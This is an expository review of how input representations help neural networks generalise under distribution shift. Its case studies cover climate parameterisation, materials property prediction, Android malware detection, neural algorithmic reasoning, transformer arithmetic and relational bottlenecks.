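A learned extractor can fail when its inputs become unfamiliar, but a physics formula doesn't fail in this way because it has no training distribution. In some sciences, researchers know formulas that turn raw measurements into quantities that vary less between settings. A network that receives these quantities may avoid inputs far outside its training range, even in settings where the raw measurements would be. The most detailed example comes from climate science, and it also shows that an input can become more stable without losing detail.

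### Predicting small-scale weather on a warmer planet

A climate model divides the atmosphere into columns about 100 kilometres wide. Clouds and turbulence are much smaller, and simulating them directly takes too much computing for long projections, so the model has to estimate how they heat and moisten each column. Beucler and colleagues trained neural networks to make this estimate from the humidity and temperature at 30 heights, the surface pressure, the sunlight, and two flows of heat from the surface. For each height, the networks predict the total moistening, the total heating, and the separate heating by infrared and solar radiation.

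The main networks were trained on a simulated ocean planet 4 degrees colder than a reference climate similar to today's. They were tested on one 4 degrees warmer than the reference, a shift of 8 degrees. The tropics are hardest because the warm planet's tropical seas are hotter than any on the cold planet. Beucler and colleagues cite an earlier network of the same kind that worked with 1 or 2 degrees of warming but made large errors at 4.

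### Why relative humidity stays in range

Specific humidity $q$, the mass of water vapour per mass of air, has a ceiling, because vapour condenses once the air is saturated, and the ceiling rises steeply with temperature. Relative humidity divides the vapour present by this ceiling:

$$\mathrm{RH}\approx\frac{R_v}{R_d}\,\frac{p\,q}{e_{\text{sat}}(T)},$$

where $p$ is the air pressure, $e_{\text{sat}}(T)$ is the pressure of water vapour at saturation, and $R_v\approx461$ and $R_d\approx287$ are the gas constants of water vapour and dry air.

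At 20 °C, $e_{\text{sat}}$ is about 2,340 pascals, so air at a pressure of 100,000 pascals can contain at most 14.6 grams of vapour per kilogram. At 28 °C, $e_{\text{sat}}$ is about 3,780 pascals and the maximum is 23.5 grams. A network trained on air no warmer than 20 °C has therefore never received an input as high as 18 grams. But 18 grams at 28 °C is a relative humidity of 77%, an ordinary value in the training data, where 11.2 grams at 20 °C gives the same relative humidity.

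The saturation deficit is less stable. It rises from 3.4 grams in the cooler air to 5.5 grams in the warmer air because warmer air can hold more water vapour.

Relative humidity is a ratio of two pressures, so its units cancel and it is dimensionless. Scientists often use dimensionless quantities because their values don't depend on the choice of units, but being dimensionless doesn't by itself make an input stable. Specific humidity, a ratio of two masses, is also dimensionless, and it still shifts with warming. Relative humidity is stable because its numerator and denominator grow by similar factors. Beucler and colleagues also distinguish their method from making inputs dimensionless, and two of their three rewritten inputs have units.

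### Temperature and evaporation

Temperature near the ground rises almost uniformly as the climate warms, so subtracting each temperature from the one near the surface removes most of the shift at low altitudes. About 1.5 kilometres up, this reduced the Hellinger distance between the cold-climate and warm-climate distributions from 64% to 6%. About 14 kilometres up, it increased the distance from 34% to 54%, because temperatures there hardly change with warming while the surface temperature does.

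Beucler and colleagues therefore used plume buoyancy, the upward acceleration of an imaginary parcel of air that rises from the surface without mixing with its surroundings:

$$B\approx g\,\frac{T_{\text{parcel}}-T}{T}.$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $T$ is the temperature of the surrounding air. A parcel 1 degree warmer than surrounding air at 250 kelvin accelerates upwards at about 0.04 m/s². The parcel's temperature depends on the heat it had at the surface and on its moisture there, which releases heat as it condenses on the way up. When the whole column warms, both temperatures rise, so much of the change cancels in the difference between them. Buoyancy also directly affects the answer, because rising air produces the clouds.

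The third input, the latent heat flux, is the energy that evaporation carries away from the surface. It grows with warming because warmer air can take up more vapour. Beucler and colleagues divided it by the saturation deficit near the surface, which leaves a quantity roughly proportional to wind speed and air density. The saturation deficit was a poor replacement for specific humidity, but it works as a divisor because it grows at a similar rate to evaporation.

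The distance between distributions is useful for rejecting bad candidate quantities but not for choosing among good ones, because a smaller distance did not always mean better predictions. Dividing the latent heat flux by specific humidity gave a slightly smaller distance (9.5% compared with 9.9%) but worse results in the new climate. Buoyancy gave the best predictions overall, even though it shifted more than temperature minus surface temperature at the lower height and more than raw temperature at the upper height.

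### Errors in the cold and warm climates

Beucler and colleagues rewrote the inputs one at a time, trained all the networks on data from the cold planet, and compared their mean squared errors in the tropics.

| Inputs rewritten | Error in the cold tropics | Error in the warm tropics |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | About 10 times the cold error |
| Humidity | Almost unchanged | 5 to 10 times lower than with raw inputs |
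| Humidity and temperature | Almost unchanged | Lower again for all four outputs |
| Humidity, temperature and latent heat flux | Almost unchanged | Lower again, except for solar heating |

After the last step, the error in the warm tropics was within about 25% of the error of a network trained on raw data from the warm climate itself. The warm climate is harder to predict even for a network trained on it, so without this comparison, readers could mistake the remaining increase in error for a failure to generalise.

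The next table gives errors for the whole planet, in (W/m²)². The last column gives errors under a different shift, to a planet that is equally cold but has continents and seasons. For regularisation, two of the networks used dropout, which switches off random units, and batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network.

| Model trained on the cold ocean planet | Same planet | 8 degrees warmer | With continents |
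|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, raw inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Linear regression, rewritten inputs | 295 | 671 | 245 |
| Network, raw inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Network, rewritten inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| Regularised network, raw inputs | 205 | 3,225 | 258 |
| Regularised network, rewritten inputs | 198 | 483 | 224 |

Rewriting the inputs cut the network's error in the warm climate by four fifths without increasing it in the cold one. The raw-input network's error in the warm climate also rose as training in the cold climate continued, while the error of the network with rewritten inputs mostly kept falling.

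Linear regression had a higher error than the raw-input network on the training planet but a much lower one after the warming, because it has too few adjustable weights to err as badly outside the training range. Regularisation greatly reduced the raw-input network's error on the planet with continents but increased it under warming, so it could not replace rewriting the inputs.

The rewritten inputs were designed for a change in temperature and did not help with every shift. When the networks trained on the cold planet with continents were tested on the equally cold ocean planet, the error was 247 with raw inputs and 312 with rewritten ones. Beucler and colleagues note that scaling the latent heat flux works less well over land, where evaporation doesn't follow the same law.

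The researchers used some shifted data to choose how to rewrite the inputs. They trained no network on a warmer climate, but they ranked the candidate rewritings by their results in the reference climate, 4 degrees warmer than the training one, and then confirmed the ranking at 8 degrees. Designers who can't test on any intermediate shift would have to rely on theory alone. Testing one input at a time can also be misleading. Rewriting only the temperature seemed to do harm, and its benefit appeared only when humidity was rewritten too.

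### A change of coordinates that keeps all the information

By itself, relative humidity is an abstraction of the air's state, because it gives cool air with 11.2 grams of vapour and warm air with 18 grams the same description. But a network that also receives temperature and pressure can recover the specific humidity:

$$q\approx\frac{R_d}{R_v}\,\frac{e_{\text{sat}}(T)}{p}\,\mathrm{RH}.$$

The first step therefore discards no information. It is an invertible change of coordinates, like describing a point on a map by its distance and direction from a fixed point instead of by two grid numbers.

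The later steps remove temperature from the input, but it can still be recovered in ordinary conditions. At the lowest height, buoyancy and relative humidity determine the temperature unless the air is exactly saturated. The buoyancy at each height then gives the temperatures above, and multiplying to undo the rescaling of the latent heat flux recovers its original value. The fully rewritten input has as many numbers as the raw one and essentially the same information.

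The improvement is therefore not evidence that removing detail helps. An invertible change of coordinates does not change the lowest achievable error in any climate. It also does not change the Hellinger distance between the joint distributions of all the inputs, although the distances for single variables may shrink. Bringing the joint distributions closer together would require discarding information.

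The new coordinates help because they change the relation the network has to learn. Suppose it rains whenever relative humidity exceeds 90%. The rule is a single threshold in relative humidity, but in specific humidity the threshold rises with temperature, from 13.1 grams at 20 °C to 21.2 grams at 28 °C. Training data that stops at 20 °C doesn't include the higher thresholds. The raw-input network could in principle work out relative humidity for itself, but it can fit its training data without getting the formula right at higher temperatures.

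A further result supports this explanation. When networks learned from both the cold and the warm planet, so that neither climate was new, those with rewritten inputs still did better in about 95% of comparisons. The rewritten inputs thus make the relation easier to learn even without a shift.

The second result comes from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input. The raw-input network appeared to combine humidity and temperature from many heights, while the network with rewritten inputs appeared to rely mostly on values near the height it was predicting. The formula for buoyancy already accounts for the link between the surface and the air above. This result is less certain than the first because two simpler methods, based on the linear models' weights and the networks' gradients, suggested that the rewritten relation also spans many heights.

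### Running the network inside a climate model

All these errors were measured on recorded data. In use, the network's predictions change the simulated atmosphere, which then supplies the network's next input. Small errors can add up until the simulation crashes or reaches a state unlike anything in the training data, so the input may shift even if the climate stays the same.

In *Navigating the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in the climate the networks had learned from. They trained 330 networks for each of nine designs, with randomly chosen sizes and training settings, and ran each network inside a climate model for up to a simulated year. The standard design included relative humidity among its inputs. Other designs replaced it with specific humidity or removed one of the other inputs. The table gives the share of runs that lasted the year and the median temperature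 error of those that did.

| Input | Runs that lasted | Temperature error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.7% | 3.48 K |
| Specific humidity instead of relative | 16.6% | 3.61 K |
| Without heating and moistening at the previous step | 10.0% | 4.28 K |
| Without wind | 44.5% | 3.48 K |
| Without ozone | 56.0% | 3.69 K |
| Without the sun's angle | 53.9% | 3.34 K |

These results distinguish the effect of changing coordinates from that of losing information. Going back to specific humidity kept the information but cut the share of surviving runs by more than half, with no statistically detectable change in the survivors' error. Removing inputs had mixed effects. Removing the previous step worsened both survival and accuracy. Removing ozone let more runs survive but raised their temperature error, as one would expect, since ozone affects heating in the upper atmosphere. Removing the sun's angle,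 which the amount of sunlight nearly determines, also increased survival.

Accuracy on recorded data did not reliably predict these results. Training with absolute instead of squared errors improved accuracy on recorded data and survival, but raised the temperature error inside the climate model by 1.16 K. Removing dropout also improved accuracy on recorded data, but lowered both survival and the temperature error. Chance differences between networks were large. The network with the smallest temperature biases of all 2,970 used specific humidity as an input, so a comparison of a few networks could easily have favoured the wrong input.

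Lin, Bhouri and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations*, used a harder test, a climate 4 degrees warmer than the training one. Only 4.5% of runs lasted a year with specific humidity as an input, and 13% with relative humidity. Adding wind, ozone and the sun's angle to relative humidity raised the share to 23%, although networks with these additions were less accurate on recorded data from the warmer climate than networks without them. In the earlier study, leaving out ozone or the sun's angle had increased survival. The two studies differ in both the climate and the other inputs, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

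Among runs that lasted in both climates, error in the training climate accounted for 82% of the variation in temperature error in the warmer climate, but only 40% without the specific-humidity networks. Much of this relationship therefore came from the difference between specific humidity, a poor input, and the better inputs. Accuracy in the training climate was much less useful for choosing among the better inputs.

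This result is weaker than the one on recorded data but doesn't contradict it. The 2024 study rewrote only the humidity, left temperature and latent heat flux in their raw form, and added the feedback between network and atmosphere. Lin and colleagues conclude that the changes they tried don't remove the need to train on several climates. The 2023 study also supports training on several climates. When two thirds of the training data came from colder and warmer planets, with the total amount unchanged, survival in the original climate rose from 42.7% to 70%.

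### Describing atoms by their properties

In materials science, the simplest way to represent chemical elements in a model's input is a one-hot code, which reserves one position in a list for each element. It works like the identity symbols for objects in the image-matching tasks. The code makes calcium as different from strontium, which is chemically similar, as it is from oxygen, and a network trained without calcium never learns useful weights for calcium's position.

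*Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction* (Fu, Omee and Hu, 2024) compares this code with three alternatives. The first lists nine properties of the element, such as its group in the periodic table and its radius, each sorted into a few ranges. The second comes from a language model trained on scientific texts about materials. The third comes from a network trained to predict the formation energy of about 69,000 materials (the energy released or absorbed when a material forms from its elements).

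The researchers removed every compound containing calcium from the training data and tested the prediction network on those compounds. The network received only each material's chemical formula. The table gives mean absolute errors for formation energy, in electronvolts per atom, and band gap, in electronvolts. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current.

| Code for each element | Formation energy, familiar | Formation energy, calcium | Band gap, familiar | Band gap, calcium |
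|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.088 | 0.254 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Nine properties | 0.084 | 0.130 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Learned from texts | 0.079 | 0.095 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Learned from formation energies | 0.081 | 0.088 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The physical descriptions were somewhat better on familiar elements and much better on calcium so, as with relative humidity, the gain came without a loss near the training distribution. The reason is probably the same too. Calcium's group and period identify it uniquely, so the list of properties doesn't merge it with any other element. The list only places calcium near magnesium and strontium, and the network can generalise from them.

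The nine properties give the cleanest comparison. The two learned codes did even better, but part of their advantage probably comes from earlier exposure to calcium, which was almost certainly in their own training data. One of them was also trained on formation energies, the quantity used in one of the tests.

When Fu and colleagues made calcium rare in the training data instead of removing it, the one-hot code's formation energy error on the calcium test fell from 0.254 to 0.100, almost the same as the 0.098 error with the nine physical properties. The physical description therefore matters most when an element is absent from the training data.

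The physical codes helped little when the property values themselves went out of range. In another test, the researchers withheld the materials with the highest values of each property from training. Errors for formation energy were about 20 times as large on these materials as on familiar ones, whichever code the network received. For the refractive index, the physical codes did better than the one-hot code on familiar materials and worse on extreme ones. This reversal is weak evidence about which input to choose, because every code did worse on the extreme materials than always guessing the test set's average.

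The benefit was also smaller for a network that received the full crystal structure. On the formation-energy data, that network's error on unusual structures was larger with the nine properties (0.068) than with the one-hot code (0.062).

### Whether a new material is really far away

Holding out calcium is an obvious shift, but in many materials science tests the shift is less direct. Researchers sort materials into clusters by their features, train on all clusters but one, and test on the one left out. Fu and colleagues did this with ten clusters based on chemical composition. The clusters looked well separated on a plot, but the networks often did better on the held-out cluster than on new materials from the training clusters.

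They concluded that a difference in inputs doesn't guarantee a shift that affects the model. Some of these tests may really be interpolation, with materials in the remaining clusters surrounding the new ones in the respects that determine the answer. The result doesn't prove this, because the materials in a cluster may simply be easy to predict.

*Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also raises the concern that when materials are clustered by overall structure or composition, test materials may still share local arrangements of atoms with the training data. Its benchmark, MatUQ, therefore adds a method that clusters materials by the surroundings of their individual atoms. MatUQ contains 1,375 prediction tasks from six datasets and compares 12 graph networks, which represent a material as atoms linked to their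 neighbours.

The same networks' average error on formation energy ranged from 0.037 to 0.158 electronvolts per atom, depending only on how the researchers selected the test materials. The new method, clustering by atomic surroundings, gave the largest error on five of the six datasets. On the sixth, for the refractive index, it gave a smaller error than four of the five older methods. Tan and colleagues chose the number of clusters to make the error as large as possible on most datasets, which accounts for part of the new method's larger errors.

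No network was best throughout. On the hardest test for each dataset, ALIGNN, which uses the angles between bonds as well as their lengths, had the lowest error for formation energy, band gap and superconducting temperature. CrystalFramer, a newer design, was best for refractive index and shear stiffness. SchNet, from 2018, came second on three datasets, but its average error for superconducting temperature was almost 70 million degrees.

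Lengths and angles are stable quantities because they stay the same when the crystal is rotated. The evidence is mixed on Tan and colleagues' suggestion that richer geometric descriptions generally improve generalisation. CGCNN, an older network that uses only distances, had an error of 0.175 for formation energy. ALIGNN and iComFormer both use more than distances. ALIGNN's error was 0.046, but iComFormer's was 0.138. The networks also differ in many other ways, and MatUQ doesn't vary how the elements are encoded, so it can't show whether physical descriptions of atoms would have helped.

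Its largest reported improvement also concerns training rather than inputs. Networks trained to estimate their own uncertainty had errors 70.6% lower on average across three datasets. But for six of the seven networks compared, the figures for ordinary training came from an earlier paper, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the improvement.

A high error can mean that the test materials are far from the training data or that their properties are hard to predict even with suitable training. Beucler and colleagues could distinguish these two causes because they had a network trained on data from the warm climate. The equivalent check for a cluster of materials would be to train a second network on part of that cluster and test it on the rest. If its error were just as high, the cause would be the difficulty of predicting the cluster's properties rather than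 the cluster's distance from the original training data.

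## Categories, positions and number formats in symbolic inputs

Materials scientists seldom need predictions for an element missing from their training data, but programs that detect malicious Android apps (malware) constantly encounter new symbols. Each release of the operating system adds functions that apps can call and retires others, so a detector soon becomes outdated if it learns which functions malware calls. One remedy is to replace each function with a broader category. This case suits the question well because the categories come in several sizes and the shift can be measured by the number of years between the training apps and the test apps.

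### Functions, classes, packages and families

Android's functions already form a hierarchy. The function getMessage, for example, belongs to the class java.lang.Throwable, the package java.lang and the family java. *MAMADROID* (Mariconti, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2016) presented a detector that receives only the package or family of each call. An extended version, *MaMaDroid* (Onwuzurike, Mariconti and colleagues, 2017), added classes. The 44,000 apps in its data contained more than 10 million different calls, which reduce to 5,973 classes, 340 packages or 11 families.

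MaMaDroid describes an app by the order of its calls. If $O_{jk}$ is the number of times that a call from category $k$ directly follows one from category $j$, the corresponding feature is

$$P_{jk}=\frac{O_{jk}}{\sum_i O_{ji}},$$

the probability of moving from $j$ to $k$. Families give 121 such features and packages 115,600. A random forest then classifies the app.

The results are F-measures, $F=2PR/(P+R)$, where the precision $P$ is the share of flagged apps that are malicious and the recall $R$ is the share of malicious apps that the detector flags. MaMaDroid's F-measure was up to 0.99 on apps from the same period as the training data, and averaged 0.87 a year later and 0.75 after two years. Packages did better than families within the same year (0.92 to 0.99 versus 0.88 to 0.98), but the two did not differ significantly one and two years later.

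Classes did about as well as packages in the same year, with an average gain of only 0.0012. They did worse than packages later, scoring 0.84 after one year and 0.59 after two. This is weak evidence that detail hurts far from the training data, because the class-based input was hardly finer than the package-based one. To save memory, Onwuzurike and colleagues had sorted the classes into 400 clusters, a number similar to that of the packages, according to which classes tend to occur together. A cluster can combine classes from several packages, so neither description can be computed from the other.

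A test with the same gap in years but the order reversed is more informative. When the training apps were two years newer than the test apps, the F-measure was 0.99 with classes, 0.97 with packages and 0.95 with families. Onwuzurike and colleagues explain that old functions mostly survive in later releases, so recent training apps already contain the functions that old apps call. This fits the rising side of the U-shaped curve, where the harm comes from descriptions missing from the training data. It also means that the number of years between two sets of apps does not fully measure how different they are.

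### Counting calls with and without abstraction

MaMaDroid differs from older detectors in using both categories and the order of calls. To separate their effects, Onwuzurike and colleagues built a variant called FAM, which counts how often an app uses each category and ignores the order. They compared it with DroidAPIMiner, an earlier system that counts individual calls. After one year the average F-measure was 0.81 for FAM and 0.46 for DroidAPIMiner, and after two years the scores were 0.76 and 0.42. Neither system uses the order of calls, so order can't explain FAM's lead.

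With two of the training sets, the systems even changed places as the apps got newer:

| Training malware | Test malware | Individual calls (DroidAPIMiner) | Packages (FAM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2014 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 2014 | 2015 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 2014 | 2016 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 2015 | 2015 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 2015 | 2016 | 0.65 | 0.91 |

The argument for abstraction predicts this crossover. But with the other four training sets, packages already did better in the same year. The two systems also differ in more than their level of detail. DroidAPIMiner uses the 169 calls most typical of malware, along with some of their parameters, and classifies an app by its three nearest neighbours in the training data, whereas FAM uses a random forest.

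In the last two rows, FAM's score rises from 0.67 to 0.91 when the test malware is a year newer. Ageing can't improve a detector, so something else must differ between the tests. One possible cause is the benign apps, which came from the same collection in training and testing, so that only the malware was new.

FAM and MaMaDroid use the same categories, so comparing them shows what the order of calls adds. Order helped a great deal in same-year tests, where FAM's F-measure with packages was only 0.53 to 0.89. After two years, FAM's average of 0.76 was level with MaMaDroid's 0.75. Order therefore seems to help only when the test data is close to the training data, though the same doubts about the tests apply.

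### What happens when the dates are respected

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that published scores for malware detectors, including some of their own, were inflated for two reasons. Many studies mixed apps from all years in training and testing, so detectors were trained on some apps newer than those they were tested on. Many also tested on a far higher share of malware than users encounter, which Pendlebury and colleagues estimated at about 10% of Android apps. A related mistake is to collect malware and benign apps from different periods, because a detector can then tell them apart by the version of Android they were written for.

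They retested MaMaDroid and Drebin on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Drebin is a linear classifier that receives specific permissions, function calls and other details of an app. In the table, the share of malware is the same in training and testing.

| Malware share | Split | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Random, all years mixed | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 10% | Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
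| 90% | Random, all years mixed | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 90% | Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The last two rows look excellent because the F-measure depends on the share of malware. A detector that labels every app malicious has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the malware share $\pi$, so its F-measure is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. That is 0.95 when 90% of apps are malicious and 0.18 when 10% are. MaMaDroid's best published score came from data with 86% malware, where labelling every app malicious gives 0.92.

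With a realistic share of malware, Drebin's more detailed input did better than MaMaDroid's more abstract one on both splits, and MaMaDroid's performance fell more when the split respected the apps' dates. The claim about detail predicts the opposite. But the two systems also use different classifiers and different information, since Drebin's input includes permissions and network addresses. The result is therefore only weak evidence against using categories, though it does mean that MaMaDroid gives little support for them.

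The classifier also mattered. Pendlebury and colleagues summarise a detector's monthly F-measures by the area under their curve, which amounts to an average with half weight on the first and last months. Over 24 months, this average was 0.58 for Drebin and 0.64 for a deep network with the same input, although Drebin was ahead for the first few months. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the study to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 and left out MaMaDroid because it had shown limited effectiveness in the earlier tests.

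A detector may happen to do well on one pair of training and test periods, even when the split is chronological. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) therefore recommends moving both periods forward step by step and averaging the results.

### Twelve years of apps

Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more recent test in *McNdroid*, using 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025 (excluding 2015). Each app has three descriptions. The static one lists permissions, function calls and similar items found in the app's files. The dynamic one records what the app does when it runs in an isolated environment, and the third summarises which of its functions call which others. These descriptions contain different kinds of information and can't be ordered from fine to coarse, but the study does show whether adding information hurts as the apps get newer.

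It reports F1 (the F-measure) and ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random malicious app a higher score than a random benign one. Averaged over the six classifiers in the study, the percentages are:

| Input | Measure | Same period | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static only | F1 | 90 | 41 | 32 |
| Best combination of descriptions | F1 | 91 | 43 | 40 |
| Static only | ROC-AUC | 98 | 76 | 82 |
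| Best combination of descriptions | ROC-AUC | 98 | 79 | 79 |

The additional descriptions raised F1 most on the far split, which contradicts the idea that more detail hurts far from the training data. But their ROC-AUC there was slightly lower than that of the static description alone. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the share of malware or on the threshold for raising an alarm, so much of the difference in F1 may come from where the threshold happened to lie. The scores also varied widely between test periods, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 points for many F1 figures, and the study picked the best combination separately for each classifier and split. Neither measure gives good grounds for adding or removing a description.

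Kamol and colleagues built the static input's vocabulary from 2013 apps alone to avoid using knowledge of the future. This limits the input in later years because a permission or function that first appeared in 2020 has no position in it, much like an object without its own position in the image-matching tasks.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, keep the detailed input and try to make the classifier ignore what changes. Their example is Airpush, a family of apps that push unwanted advertisements. Its 2014 version used a timer to show a notification every 24 hours. A later version triggered notifications differently because Android 8 had restricted background activity. Both versions fetched the advertisements over the internet and asked for permission to do so, and Drebin's detailed features record this.

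The method divides the training apps by date into environments $e$ and looks for features $\phi(x)$ whose relation to the label $y$ is the same in each:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid\phi(x),e]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid\phi(x),e'].$$

Zheng and colleagues report that this method slowed the decline on ten years of apps, mostly in the early period after training. The method uses dated examples to identify which details are unstable, whereas MaMaDroid's designers had to judge this themselves when they chose the categories.

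### Numbering the nodes of a graph

Some symbols carry information only through their order. Researchers in neural algorithmic reasoning train networks to reproduce classical algorithms from examples of inputs and outputs. One such algorithm, depth-first search, explores a graph (a set of nodes joined by edges) by following one path as far as it can before turning back. Where the path forks, it goes to the unvisited neighbour with the lowest number. The network therefore has to identify which of two nodes has the lower number, but the size of the difference is irrelevant.

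CLRS, the standard benchmark, gives node $i$ of an $n$-node graph the number $(i-1)/n$, so the numbers in a 16-node graph run from 0 to 0.94 in steps of 0.0625. In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) took a network that was perfect on such graphs and tested it on the first 16 nodes of 64-node graphs. These subgraphs have the same structure as the training graphs, but their numbers run only from 0 to 0.23. The network failed, so it had apparently learned something about the spacing of the numbers as well as their order.

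To prevent this, the researchers replaced the evenly spaced numbers in half of the training graphs with random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted from lowest to highest. The test graphs kept their even spacing. As an alternative, they tried the position codes of the original transformer, which represent each position by a set of sine and cosine values. Networks trained on 16 nodes and tested on 64 had these accuracies:

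| Task | Even spacing | Random spacing | Transformer codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 25.4% | 31.7% | 11.9% |
| Maximum subarray | 26.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |
| Matrix chain order | 80.7% | 92.1% | 31.0% |
| Breadth-first search | 100% | 100% | 49.4% |
| Average of seven tasks that depend on order | 60.5% | 66.2% | 24.5% |

Randomising the spacing makes it useless as a cue during training, as random painting styles did for texture. The network still receives exact numbers, so this isn't an abstraction of the input. Mahdavi and colleagues also designed a code that doesn't change when all the numbers are shifted or rescaled. That code is closer to a true abstraction, but random spacing did better.

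Random spacing raised the average across all 24 tasks modestly, from 69.2% to 71.1%, while increasing the number of training graphs from 1,000 to 100,000 had raised it from 60.9% to 69.2%. In CLRS, larger graphs differ from small ones in more than their numbering, because their nodes also have more neighbours. The researchers therefore varied the number of nodes and the number of neighbours separately, and found that which change left accuracy lower depended on the task. Accuracy for depth-first search was 81.8% with twice as many nodes and 98.9% with twice as many neighbours per node. For Prim's algorithm, which finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all nodes, the figures were 95.3% and 85.7%.

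High scores on these larger graphs can be misleading too. One of the tasks is to find bridges, the edges whose removal splits a connected part of the graph in two. The best network reached over 98% on the 64-node test graphs, where nearly all the bridges lay on chains that stuck out from the main part. Mahdavi and colleagues then built 1,000 pairs of graphs, each graph made of two dense clusters. In one graph of each pair, a single edge joined the clusters and was therefore a bridge. In the other, a second edge joined them, so the first was no longer a bridge. The network got both graphs right in seven pairs, compared with about 250 expected from guessing.

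### Writing numbers so that a network can add them

Small transformers that learn to add short numbers usually fail on longer ones, and both the order of the digits and the way the network keeps track of their positions contribute to this. In the school method, one starts with the units. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the digits in place $i$ and $c_i$ is the carry, then

$$s_i=(a_i+b_i+c_i)\bmod 10,\qquad c_{i+1}=\left\lfloor\frac{a_i+b_i+c_i}{10}\right\rfloor .$$

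Each digit of a sum depends only on the two digits in its column and a carry. But a transformer generates its answer from left to right, so in ordinary notation it must produce the leading digit first, and that digit can depend on all the others. For example, changing 4,999 + 5,000 to 4,999 + 5,001 changes the first digit of the sum from 9 to 1. Writing all numbers in reverse, units first, removes this difficulty.

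The network also has to match digits that have the same place value. Ordinary position codes count from the beginning of the text, so the distance between matching digits changes with the length of the numbers. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, gave each digit a code for its place within its own number, so that digits with the same place value get the same code. In training, they started the codes at a random value so that the codes for later places, such as the 80th, would occur even with short numbers. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, their best networks added 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy.

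*Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) gives digits with the same place value in the two numbers and the answer the same position, which extended addition from 30 digits in training to 200 in testing. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) went from 40 digits to 100 with a similar combination of reversed digits and position codes, but success varied greatly with the random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

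Reversal and place codes both preserve the numbers in full, since a sum needs every digit. Reversal is a change of coordinates like those in the climate networks. The place codes let the network ignore a digit's position in the text, which is irrelevant to addition, and they build in the knowledge that digits in the same place belong together. They are less suited to multiplication, where each digit of one number must be multiplied by every digit of the other.

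### Passing on only comparisons

The idea that only relations matter can also be built into a network. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, review networks in which the part that reasons about a set of objects never receives the objects themselves. An encoder $\phi$ turns each object $x_i$ into a list of numbers, and the network passes on only the inner products

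$$r(x_i,x_j)=\langle\phi(x_i),\phi(x_j)\rangle,$$

which measure how similar two objects are. If a dog, a cat and the same dog appear in a row, and identical objects score 1 and different ones 0, the reasoning part receives

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The model receives the same matrix for any sequence of three objects in which only the first and third are alike, such as a plane, a car and the same plane. What it learns about this pattern therefore applies to objects it was not trained on.

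In one experiment, researchers trained several networks on such patterns using a set of 100 objects, and varied how many objects they withheld from training. With none withheld, most of the networks did well. When 95 were withheld and the test used just those, only the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, which has a relational bottleneck, still generalised well. It could learn a pattern from as few as four examples. Networks with a similar memory but no such bottleneck needed about ten times as much training data and generalised less well.

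The number of withheld objects is an unusually clean measure of the shift, and the result is among the clearest in favour of abstraction. It holds for tasks in which the relations are enough to determine the answer, which is how Webb and colleagues define a relational task. Two ripe tomatoes produce the same matrix as two unripe ones, so no network behind this bottleneck could identify the ripe pair. The encoder can also fail by giving two different unfamiliar objects nearly the same numbers, in which case the matrix will wrongly show them as alike.

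A plain inner product is also symmetric, so it can't express that one object is larger than another. The Abstractor, another of the networks in the review, solves this by using two different encoders, $\langle\phi(x_i),\psi(x_j)\rangle$. It learned to sort objects much faster than an ordinary transformer. But using two encoders weakens the bottleneck. If $\psi$ gives every object the same output, the product depends on $x_i$ alone and passes on one of its attributes, which the design was meant to prevent.

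### Symbols in problems for language models

Language models have a related problem in school mathematics, where changing the names or numbers in a question can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *AbstRaL*, Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025) trained models to rewrite a question with abstract symbols before solving it. "Ann picks 12 tomatoes and gives away 5" becomes a problem about $x$ and $y$ with the solution $x-y$, and a separate program fills in the numbers. With this method, the models lost less accuracy when the researchers changed names and numbers or added irrelevant clauses.

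Here the model produces the abstraction itself and can get it wrong. Models trained only to imitate examples of good rewriting often produced symbols that didn't match the question, and reinforcement learning worked better. The improvement therefore depends on training the rewriting step as well as on having symbols.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, gave models the same puzzles as text and as images, which changed the form of the input but not the task. In each puzzle, a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. With text, some models matched human accuracy, but their stated rules relied on superficial regularities more often than people's did. With images, accuracy fell sharply. Many of the stated rules were still correct, but the models often failed to apply them.

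The text and the image describe the same grid, so neither is coarser. With the text, the model does not have to read colours and positions from pixels, just as it did not with the symbolic labels in the image-matching tasks. The study also shows that accuracy alone can mislead, because accuracy overstated the models' grasp of the rules in one format and understated it in the other.

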